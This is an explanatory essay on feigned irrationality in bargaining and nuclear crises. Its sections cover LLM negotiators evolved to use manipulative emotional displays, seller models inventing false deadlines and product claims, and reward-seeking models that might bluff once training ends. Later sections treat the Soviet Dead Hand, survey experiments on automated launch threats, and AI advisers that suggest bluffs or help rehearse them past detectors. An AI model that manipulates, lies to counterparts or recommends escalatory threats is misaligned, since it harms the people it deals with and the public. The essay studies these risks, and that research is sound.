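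This set-up meets all the conditions for learning a manipulative display. Emotional displays could sway the sellers, who remembered nothing from earlier negotiations, and only the current deal earned a reward. The software inserted emotions at random, so it tried every display, even those a polite model would rarely have produced on its own.

The evolved buyers saved more than buyers with no emotional instructions or one constant emotion in all nine pairings of three models. In a separate test of how many generations the evolution needed, savings rose from 11% of the asking price after one generation to 42% after five, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%.

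Buyers instructed to show constant anger or disgust often got better prices than buyers given no instructions. GPT-5-mini sellers responded to both emotions but not to sadness or fear, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers responded more to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers barely responded to any constant negative emotion, although they too conceded more to the evolved buyers. Which display works therefore depends on the seller's model, so an agent trained against one model could learn a display that fails against another.

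Long and colleagues found that negative emotions also made negotiations more likely to collapse, as insults did in NegotiationArena. Evolved buyers could avoid many of these collapses by changing emotions during the conversation. Selection strongly favored this because a collapsed negotiation scored zero. If the score had been the average price of completed deals only, angrier buyers might well have scored highest.

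Long and colleagues varied how randomly the buyer moved between emotions. Buyers saved 18% with the most rigid setting and 37% with a moderate one, which hardly lengthened negotiations. With the most random setting they saved 42%, but negotiations took about three rounds longer than with the most rigid one. Sellers may have conceded because the buyer seemed volatile, or a buyer who tries several emotions may be more likely to reach one that works on the particular seller. Giving some sellers the same emotions in a smoother order would help separate the two explanations.

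The optimisation changed the buyers' instructions but not the internal settings of their language models, so the models did not themselves learn to feign anything. They acted out whatever emotion the evolved table gave them. A user could do the same to a commercial model without access to its training. An angry buyer of a second-hand sofa threatens little worse than walking away, so these are emotional displays rather than full madman strategies.

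Long and colleagues report that sellers learned high-pressure tactics through EvoEmo, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and making false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. But EvoEmo evolved only the buyers' emotions, so the sellers' tactics must have come from their existing training and instructions, perhaps in response to the buyers. The tactics are evidence that some models will use false deadlines and lies without a persona prompt, but not that EvoEmo taught them to.

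### When bargaining is a small part of training

Most commercial language models practise many tasks during reinforcement learning, and an outburst that wins a discount doesn't help a model write software. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over more varied tasks will favour strategies that work across many of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward in the current situation and does that.

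An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests the same. In that model, reward-seeking could win out even when it was very rare at first, provided the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more varied the training had to be.

Together, the two works suggest two ways a model could come to feign irrationality, though neither is about negotiation. A model trained mainly to haggle might acquire a fixed habit of outbursts, and would probably keep having them for a while in settings where they didn't help. A model with broad training might have no such habit and still use the madman strategy when it judged that doing so would be rewarded.

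The second possibility, reward-seeking, weakens the conclusion that training can't teach a model to feign irrationality if the model never tries it. Training on coding and mathematics could reinforce reward-seeking, which the model could then combine with what it had read about Nixon's madman strategy. It might make its first convincing madman threat only after training had ended. To detect this, a developer could tell the model in some tests that only the final price counts, and in others that the other side's trust counts too. A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour between the tests, while one with a fixed habit should feign irrationality in both.

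### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

Developers can also decide what kind of bargaining to reward. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was talking to law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Some retellings said that Anthropic was hiring lawyers to teach the agents. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI帮你讨价还价？*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the company's thinking and reported that Anthropic was seeking the firms' advice. Colliander (2026), in the Swedish report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, also describes the company as consulting law firms. Anthropic declined to comment, so there is no public confirmation that it has hired any of the firms for this purpose or used their advice in training.

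In the newsletter *‘The Art of the AI Deal’. Anthropic, OpenAI & Microsoft. ARD #187*, Parekh (2026) describes partnerships with law firms to work out how to add negotiation to the training data. This comes from his commentary on the story, but his summary of the newspaper's report mentions only talks.

Anthropic reportedly wanted to know how lawyers represent a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. It was also studying what norms its models should follow when they meet agents with conflicting goals, including how often to check with the user and how suspicious to be of the other side. The level of suspicion matters a great deal when the other side may be feigning irrationality. An agent that believes every display of irrationality rewards opponents for faking it, and opponents that are learning will then fake it more often. But if the agent never believes these displays, it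 may walk away from someone who really can't concede any more.

In Anthropic's September book-trading experiment, agents instructed to be ruthless came out slightly ahead, 凤凰网 reports, while some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users wanted less so that everyone would get one. A developer that rewarded only each user's own result would push its agents towards the ruthless style. The developer would also need to know what each user wanted. Anthropic found that after a short chat with a participant, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with that person's on only 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. An agent that held out because of such a ranking could easily be refusing a book its user would have preferred.

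According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. If such a document set a minimum price and the other side could verify it, the agent could believably refuse a lower offer without seeming angry or mad, much as Schelling's house buyer could after making his bet. But the refusal would be less believable if the user could sign a new document in a few seconds, because the user would still be nearly as free to back down.

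## Threats handed over to automated launch systems

A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons may not be believed, because he can still decide not to launch, much as a user can sign a new price limit in seconds. He could hand the decision to a machine that doesn't weigh the costs, so that he wouldn't have to feign irrationality himself. This would be a commitment tactic, like throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken while the other driver watches.

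### What the Soviet Dead Hand automated

The Soviet Union built a system of this general kind for use after an American nuclear attack. Its technical name was Perimeter, but some people called it Dead Hand (Thompson, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, 2009). In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair used a Soviet test in November 1984 and interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to reconstruct how it worked.

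In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would activate the system by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Equipment at the station would then monitor communications with the General Staff and check for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both explosions and a loss of contact, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it to rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles would then launch without any action by their crews.

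Accounts differ on how much this left for people to do. Blair wrote that a small team at the radio station carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The writer David Hoffman gave the team a bigger role in an interview on Daily Kos (2009). He described three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground, who had the authority to launch if they confirmed that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. He said the Soviets also planned a version without the officers but gave it up as too risky.

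An officer with a checklist may be more predictable than a head of government, but he can still refuse. Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had described the system to him, what he would do if he were alone in the bunker. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

American presidents authorised some generals and admirals in advance to launch under certain conditions, in case the country's leadership was lost. Blair (2014) wrote that this was unacceptable in a Soviet political culture of central control, so the Soviets automated retaliation instead, although, if Hoffman is right, they still had to trust a few officers.

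### Why a secret machine deters poorly

A doomsday machine can discourage an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. The Soviets kept their system secret. American intelligence tracked the two missiles they fired 40 minutes apart in the 1984 exercise, but Blair wrote that the test had seemed unremarkable. The system can't have done much to make Soviet retaliation more credible in Washington, and it added a new way for a nuclear war to start by accident.

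*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson as saying that the Soviets kept the system secret out of habit and because they worried that the Americans would disable it if they knew about it. But Thompson was more interested in his discovery that they had also built it "to deter themselves".

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview that radar would confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). A Soviet leader who waited for better evidence might be dead before he could order a response, so he had a reason to launch early, perhaps on a false alarm. Guaranteed retaliation would let him wait, and for that purpose only the Soviet leaders had to believe in the machine. One of Thompson's sources said the point was "to cool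 down all these hotheads" (reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*).

Dead Hand also addressed a different problem from the madman strategy. Most people would expect a country to want revenge after a nuclear attack, so the Soviets mainly worried about whether they would be able to retaliate. A leader who uses nuclear threats to get his way has the weapons but must convince others that he is willing to use them. Dead Hand would not have helped Khrushchev with his 1959 threat over Berlin, because its sensors responded to nuclear explosions, not tanks.

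### A Russian threat over Estonia

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether a state could help shield an invasion by announcing an automated launch system. They ran three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Schwartz also ran the earlier survey experiments on leaders who seem mad.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All respondents first read that Putin had warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. This warning didn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read another version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had ignored this warning.

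In the first study, half of the respondents were told that Putin would make the final decision himself. The other half were told that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. To measure the threat's credibility, the study asked everyone to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. It also asked whether they would support crossing it.

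Schwartz and Horowitz tested this version on 800 members of the public in September 2023. Openly threatening nuclear use had a large effect with or without the computer. The share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation increased these effects. Respondents who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of the others.

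The second study, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, was a harder test. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the red line.

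In October 2024 they gave the softer wording to 117 Members of Parliament. The sample was small, so each MP read both versions of the nuclear threat in random order. The table shows how automation changed the answers in each study, compared with the same threat under human control.

| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
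| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The result for MPs matters most, because they are closest to the people who would make the decision, but it is also the least certain. The nine-point difference amounts to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale of support, the difference was only 0.18 points. Schwartz and Horowitz report a 4% probability of a difference at least that large if automation had no effect, but they appear to have counted only differences in the direction they predicted. Counting both directions would raise the probability to about 8%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

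Openly threatening nuclear use changed MPs' minds more than automation did, so a leader who wanted to frighten them could have got most of the effect without automating the decision. An open threat raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use from 34.3% to 38.5% even when Putin kept control. Handing the decision to a computer raised it only slightly further, to 39.1%.

### Caution without more belief

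Automation made MPs more willing to give way but, oddly, did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Similarly, in the first study, the higher perceived chance of nuclear use explained somewhat more than 25% of automation's effect on support for crossing the red line. The rest of the effect may have come from something other than credibility.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it in a crisis. That explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who only compares average losses should treat a firm estimate of 39% and a vague estimate of 39% the same way.

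They also suggest that MPs could more easily justify backing down to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. This would make conceding less harmful to them and so lower the critical risk. Suppose a nuclear attack would do 100 units of harm to an MP's side and conceding would do 45. An MP who sees a 39% chance of attack should resist. If a good excuse reduces the harm from conceding to 38, the same MP should concede, even though the threat is no more believable.

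Fear of accidents complicates the case for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO respected the red line. The risk of such a mistake weakens the reason to comply, because the strike would hit a target that had complied. In the first study, automation raised this fear by 13 points and the credibility of the threat by 12.3 points, so the gap between the risks of resisting and complying barely changed. Respondents who weighed the two risks against each other would have had no more reason to give in.

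Schwartz and Horowitz think the fear of accidents might still push a target to back down. Fear could have that effect if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, but Putin's threat in the scenario includes no promise to do that. Respondents may also have reacted to the frightening idea of a computer controlling nuclear weapons without separating the two risks. MPs hardly differed in their fear of accidents, perhaps because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it.

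### Proving that the machine is on

The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system exists could make such a threat less effective, and they leave that question for later research.

The history of Dead Hand shows how much doubt there could be about whether a launch system was automatic. In December 1992 Korobushin told the American interviewer John Hines that the system could launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, although it was off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the system, told Hines that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the automatic trigger and that it "was never realized". Hines and colleagues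 also recorded Surikov's claim that Korobushin himself was the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

Another Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, also said that the Soviets had stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several of the people Hines and colleagues interviewed believed the automatic trigger had gone into service. When Blair published his article, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. Interviewers could not settle the question even by talking to the designers after the Cold War, so a government would struggle to settle it by spying on them during a crisis.

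A target would also need to know that nobody could stop the launch. A government can't easily prove that a computer system has no hidden off switch, the way a driver in a game of chicken can show that his steering wheel is gone. The government could change the software after inspectors had looked at it. A close inspection could also teach an enemy how to disable the system, as the Soviets feared.

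A sensible leader would want a secret override, because it would give him the benefit of the threat without the danger. The target can work this out too. If there is an override, the machine only gives advice, and the target must again guess what a person will do.

These doubts weaken the threat but don't necessarily destroy it. Suppose the target sees a 20% chance that the machine is on and unstoppable, and otherwise expects a 5% chance that the leader would launch. The threat's credibility is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. That is enough if the critical risk is 10%, but not if it is 50%. A leader who falsely claims to have such a machine can therefore benefit even if the target only partly believes the claim, as can a leader who feigns madness.

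### A mad leader or a machine

An automated threat depends on the target's beliefs about equipment rather than a person's mind, so the leader can still look reasonable. Nixon's threat became less believable when Kissinger showed Dobrynin how carefully the administration planned its moves. Careful planning would not weaken an automated threat in this way, and it might even help convince the target that the system works.

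The target could also feel safer facing a machine with a narrow trigger than facing a madman. If the machine launches only when NATO uses missiles or aircraft against Russian forces, NATO can avoid a launch by not using them against those forces. This reassurance is limited because the machine can malfunction and its owner can announce a new red line at any time.

How easily an automated launch system might malfunction depends partly on its trigger. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and didn't pass it on. Dead Hand would have launched only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, so that false report alone could not have set it off. The machine in the Estonia scenario reacts directly to early-warning data, with nobody in Petrov's position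 to question it. Dead Hand's stricter conditions don't remove the danger, and RAND's scenarios for accidental nuclear war include one in which the system mistakenly indicates an attack.

Pretending to be mad differs most from giving up control when the target refuses to give in. A leader who has really given up control can't stop the launch, while one who is pretending can back down with some embarrassment and a weaker reputation.

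Suppose a leader gains 10 if the target concedes, loses 10 by backing down, loses 100 in a nuclear war, and gets 0 from making no threat. Feigning madness is then better than making no threat if the target concedes more than half the time. An unstoppable machine is better only if the target concedes more than about 91% of the time, and any risk of malfunction raises that figure. In the first Estonia study, 45% of the public still supported crossing the red line after an explicit nuclear threat. This suggests that a leader could not count on a 91% chance of success, although public support is not the same as the chance that a government will resist.

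The target can also do this calculation, and may doubt that a sane leader would switch the machine on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people have to design and activate an automated system, and may be able to override it. Automation therefore shifts the credibility problem from the decision to launch to the earlier decision to give up control. A leader might need some reputation for recklessness to convince others that he had given up control.

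The experiments can't separate the effect of the machine itself from the effect of what it implied about Putin. Respondents who read that he had let a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war may have concluded that he was more determined, or less sane, than they had thought. A further experiment could tell some respondents that an earlier Russian government had installed the system and locked it on. If the threat were just as effective in that version, the machine itself would explain the result, but if it were much weaker, respondents would have been reacting mainly to what the decision to automate implied about Putin.

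## What AI advisers do to a leader's bluff

Unlike an automated launch system, an AI adviser leaves the decision to attack with the leader, but it may change what he threatens and what the other side thinks he will do. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a scheme by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can bargain in front of its user, coach from beside, support a team from behind, or mediate between the two sides. An adviser sits beside or behind the leader, so the other side usually has to guess what it recommended.

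An AI adviser could affect a madman threat in four ways. It might suggest the bluff to a leader who wouldn't otherwise have tried it. The target might use its own adviser to see through the bluff. An adviser with a reputation for caution might make its user look restrained. And if both sides consult similar models, each can work out roughly what advice the other is getting.

### How common a bluff can become

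Suppose that 5% of leaders are truly mad. They always display madness, and they always carry out their threat if the target resists. Sane leaders never carry it out, but 30% of them feign madness. Among 1,000 leaders, all 50 mad ones display madness, and so do 285 of the 950 sane ones. The display is real in 50 of these 335 cases, or about 15%. If the target loses 10 by conceding and 100 if punished, its critical risk is 10%. The 15% risk is higher, so the target gives in.

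| Share of sane leaders who feign | Displays per 1,000 leaders | Chance that a display is real | Target's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 34% | Concede |
| 30% | 335 | 15% | Concede |
| 47% | About 500 | 10% | Either |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% | Resist |

Feigning madness stops working once about 47% of sane leaders do it. Until then, the target always concedes, so nobody attacks. Beyond that point, the target does better to resist every display of madness, and when it resists, all 50 leaders who really are mad attack.

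### Advisers that suggest the bluff

A sane leader benefits from feigning irrationality as long as fewer than 47% of the others do it. In Acharya and Grillo's war model, sane leaders stop at such a threshold because they know how often others bluff. An AI adviser that answers each client separately, and recommends feigning whenever it looks advantageous, could push the share well above 47% before anyone noticed.

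Current models suggest nuclear threats much more readily than nuclear attacks. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, eight models chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of their answers about crises, depending on the model, and nuclear use in less than 2%. Some of those threats would be bluffs, but a single multiple-choice question can't show what a model would advise after the target refused. Three models became more likely to choose a nuclear option when the question included a danger to the state's survival and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8 percentage points, and GPT's and GLM's by about 4. A leader who describes his position as desperate may therefore get more threatening advice. None of the questions offered feigned madness as an option.

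Some models bluff without being told to. *Age of LLM* (2026) pitted models against each other in a strategy game and let them send non-binding messages. The prompt only described the rules, but when they were losing near the end, MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed strength they lacked in about half of their messages. Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max almost never did. Winning models used this kind of language about as often as losing ones, and the researchers identified it with a word list, so some of it may be habitual boasting. The large differences between models still suggest that a leader's choice of adviser would affect how often he heard the idea of bluffing.

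An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), bears on whether AI is rasher than human advisers. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine.

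Among the remaining differences, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

Lamparth and colleagues also had the models write out the discussion within each team. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling the models to include more disagreement didn't help. Nixon's defence secretary, by contrast, objected to several of the president's plans. A leader who asks one model to play several advisers might wrongly think a bluff had held up under serious debate. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may simulate debate better.

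### Whether people take the advice

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues had CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, advise human players on moves and messages in a dozen games. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players, and reading it could help even when they didn't follow it. Similarly, a leader could reject an adviser's script for a threat but still get the idea of making one.

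Armed forces worry more that people will follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

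In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public had an 18% chance. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that it was still being tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

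Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The figure is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice. Many of the trials recorded as rejections may therefore be ones where people kept an answer that was already right.

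The cadets' resistance to bad advice about aircraft is weak evidence of how a leader would treat advice about an opponent. Cadets can compare a wing with a picture, but a leader has no way to look up whether his opponent will give in. That may make him rely more on advice, or he may trust his own judgement of people and ignore it.

### Advisers that help the target see through it

Suppose the target has an AI system that flags 60% of feigned displays as bluffs and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 30% of sane leaders feign, the system flags 171 of the 285 feigned displays and five of the 50 real ones. Only 3% of flagged displays are real, so the target should resist when it sees one. An unflagged display has a 28% chance of being real, up from 15% without the detector.

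The detector therefore defeats most bluffs but strengthens those it misses. A sane leader's chance of success falls from 100% to 40%, but an unflagged threat can support a demand almost twice as damaging to the target. If the risk of exposure deterred most bluffers and only 10% of sane leaders still feigned irrationality, an unflagged display would be real 54% of the time.

The detector also removes the limit on how common bluffing can become. Even if every sane leader bluffed, an unflagged display of irrationality would be real 10.6% of the time. That is just above the critical risk, so 40% of bluffs would still succeed, compared with none without a detector.

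The detector in this example is about as good as real ones, with an accuracy of 75% when real and feigned displays are equally common. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 years of research and found an average of 74.4% on the same measure. Large language models had not raised that average. Only 24% of the detectors reviewed were tested on data from a different source than their training data, and those did worse. Fake reviews were the most common material, used in 42% of the reports, and they are very different from a head of state's threat of war.

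Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, studied lies between people with more at stake in a negotiation, the players in a game of Diplomacy. Their detector combines the wording of a message with estimates from CICERO of three quantities:

- how much the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal if it were sincere
- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke the agreement
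- how much the sender would gain by deceiving the recipient

The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one true message. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 proposed no specific moves. A general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% of the lies but flagged about 45% of the true messages. The table shows what these error rates would mean in the example.

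| Detector | Feints flagged | Real displays flagged | Chance an unflagged display is real | Chance a flagged display is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 10% | 28% | 3% |
| Specialised Diplomacy detector | 24% | 0.1% | 19% | Under 1% |
| General-purpose language model | 55% | 45% | 18% | 12% |

With the general-purpose model, the target should concede whether or not the display is flagged, since the chance is above 10% in either case. The model's warnings would worry the target but give it no reason to act differently.

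The specialised detector looks much more useful, but it would probably lose its advantage against a madman threat. It checks whether the sender would gain by breaking his word. Carrying out a ruinous threat harms the threatener, so a detector based on interests would classify the threat as a bluff, even if the leader really was mad. The target already knows that a sane leader wouldn't attack, but needs to know whether this leader is sane.

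Older language models may be bad at that too. Lamparth and colleagues had three models simulate teams whose members were all described as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. Neither description significantly changed what the teams did with any of the models. An adviser that predicts the same behavior from sociopaths and pacifists is little help to a target trying to judge how a mad leader would act. Newer models do respond to such descriptions, as Gemini did when it played Premier Beta, but an adviser would also have to work out which description fits the leader, which is harder.

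Leaders may also use AI to write the bluff. In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a gang and have to pass as innocent. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) found that an automated detector identified a gang member in 52% of games between language models and 59% of games between people. Random guessing would have succeeded in 38% of the models' games and 40% of the people's, which accounts for a little of the gap. If the result carries over to leaders' threats, bluffs drafted by AI would be somewhat harder to detect than the human-written ones on which researchers have trained most detectors.

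A leader may ignore even a correct warning. People tend to assume that others are telling the truth, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed AI systems that confidently accused someone of lying. If the target's leader overruled half of the flags in the worked example, a feint would succeed 70% of the time instead of 40%.

### A leader with a cautious adviser

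The target may also infer something from whether a leader consults an AI at all. A truly mad leader is presumably less likely to ask a cautious adviser what to do. Suppose that 80% of sane leaders and 40% of mad leaders openly consult one. With no detector and 30% of sane leaders feigning, a display of madness is real 8% of the time if the leader consults the AI, in which case the target resists, and 34% of the time if the leader doesn't.

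A leader who wants to seem mad should hide his AI adviser or make a show of ignoring its advice. Leaked records of the AI urgently advising him to stop could serve as the kind of warning Nixon wanted his aides to spread. But the target knows that a leader can easily produce such records by typing outrageous plans into the system.

Cautious advisers can also weaken a threat by talking mad leaders out of attacking. If they dissuaded half of these leaders, the credibility of a display would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

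A restraining adviser might, however, ease the assurance problem. The target will concede only if doing so cuts its risk of attack by at least ten percentage points. If the risk is 15% when it resists and 8% when it concedes, it resists. If a cautious adviser lowers those risks to 13% and 2%, it concedes. An adviser that was firm about keeping agreements but had little influence on whether the leader carried out threats would suit a bluffer very well.

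AI advisers can sound more cautious than the actions they choose. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six recent models the same briefings and choices as students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models justified their choices mainly by citing stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Yet in the simulations with a second round, all six chose significantly more severe actions in that round than in the first. The students also escalated, and worsening events may have justified some of the escalation. A target who had read only the models' explanations would have expected milder actions.

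Users can also change how cautious an adviser is. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight nations in a wargame. They added fewer than 50 words telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, and its average escalation score fell by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48%. They tested only one model and ran each version only ten times. Still, the size of the effect is a problem for anyone trying to judge a leader by his adviser, because the target might know which model the leader uses but not what instructions were added.

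No published study appears to have tested how a known AI adviser changes a threat's credibility. Jensen and colleagues list the interaction between people and models as a topic for future research. The closest evidence comes from the surveys about a Russian threat over Estonia, but in their scenario the computer launched the weapons instead of giving advice. Researchers could adapt these surveys by telling some respondents that Putin would decide after consulting an AI system, and varying whether that system had a reputation for restraint or aggression. They would also need to ask whether respondents expected him to heed its advice.

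### When both sides ask similar models

A target with access to the same model as the leader can test what it would advise a sane leader in his position. Suppose the model recommends feigning madness in 60 of 100 runs, and sane leaders follow its advice. A display of madness is then real only 8% of the time, so the target resists. The leader can run the same test and find that his bluff is too obvious.

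A leader with access to the target's detector can also rehearse, rewriting his message until the detector no longer flags it. In the worked example, all 285 feints would then go unflagged, along with 45 of the 50 real displays. Of these unflagged displays, 14% would be real, which is enough for the target to concede to every bluffer. The five flagged displays would all come from mad leaders who hadn't rehearsed, so a target that still read a flag as a sign of bluffing would resist only leaders who meant what they said.

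*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme case of shared advice, in which a single model controlled all eight nations in each wargame over 14 simulated days. The study used five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. The nations built up their armed forces under every model, and none significantly calmed a crisis over the course of the games. Escalation sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn.

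Nuclear attacks were rare in most of these games. In the scenario that began peacefully, they made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and none of those of GPT-4 or Claude 2. For the version of GPT-4 without safety training, the figure was about 7%. Some models justified violence as a way to deter rivals or strike first. Rivera and colleagues never mixed models within a game, so every nation could have predicted its rivals by consulting its own reasoning. This evidently didn't produce calm, but without mixed games for comparison, the results can't show whether sharing a model made things better or worse.

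Different companies' models are less alike than this arrangement suggests. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in crisis advice between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of their eight models. Solopova and colleagues found moderate agreement among their six models, with a score of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the students lowered the score to 0.39, so the models resembled each other only slightly more than they resembled the students.

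Even the same model may give two governments different advice. For 24% of the crisis questions in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Changing the country from the United States to North Korea also raised the average share of nuclear options from 10% to 31%. A target would need many attempts and a good guess at the leader's prompt to estimate how often the model recommends a bluff, and it still couldn't tell whether the model had recommended this one.

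### Whether AI advice steadies a crisis

Some researchers expect AI to make leaders more careful. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI is mainly useful for mapping the many ways a crisis could unfold, with people still making the decisions. He ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay thinks strategic disasters come less from pure irrationality than from overconfidence in simple ideas about how a war will go, and that considering a wider range of scenarios could correct this overconfidence.

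His exercises with human players produced similar results, but this is weaker support than it seems. He had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so it may have repeated what strategists already believed.

Elbaum and Panter also think the alarm is premature, since simple instructions reduced escalation so much in their test. They think governments will use these models anyway, so it is better to teach officials how to control them. This approach suits a government that wants to avoid escalation, but a leader planning a madman threat would want different instructions, which would presumably be just as easy to write.

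Lamparth and colleagues advise caution because the models they tested had strategic preferences that nobody could fully predict or guarantee. Rivera and colleagues worry that people overloaded with information will approve an AI's proposals with little thought, which would leave it in charge in practice. Jensen and colleagues add that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal. More believable threats might not help, since Payne found that in his simulation, conflict sped up when both sides found each other highly credible.

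The disagreement over bluffs depends partly on what counts as steadying. In the worked example without a detector, the target concedes to all 335 displays, losing 10 each time, and nobody attacks. With the detector, it concedes to 159 displays and resists 176. Its average loss per display falls to 6.2 and bluffers do worse, but five of the leaders it resists are mad and attack.

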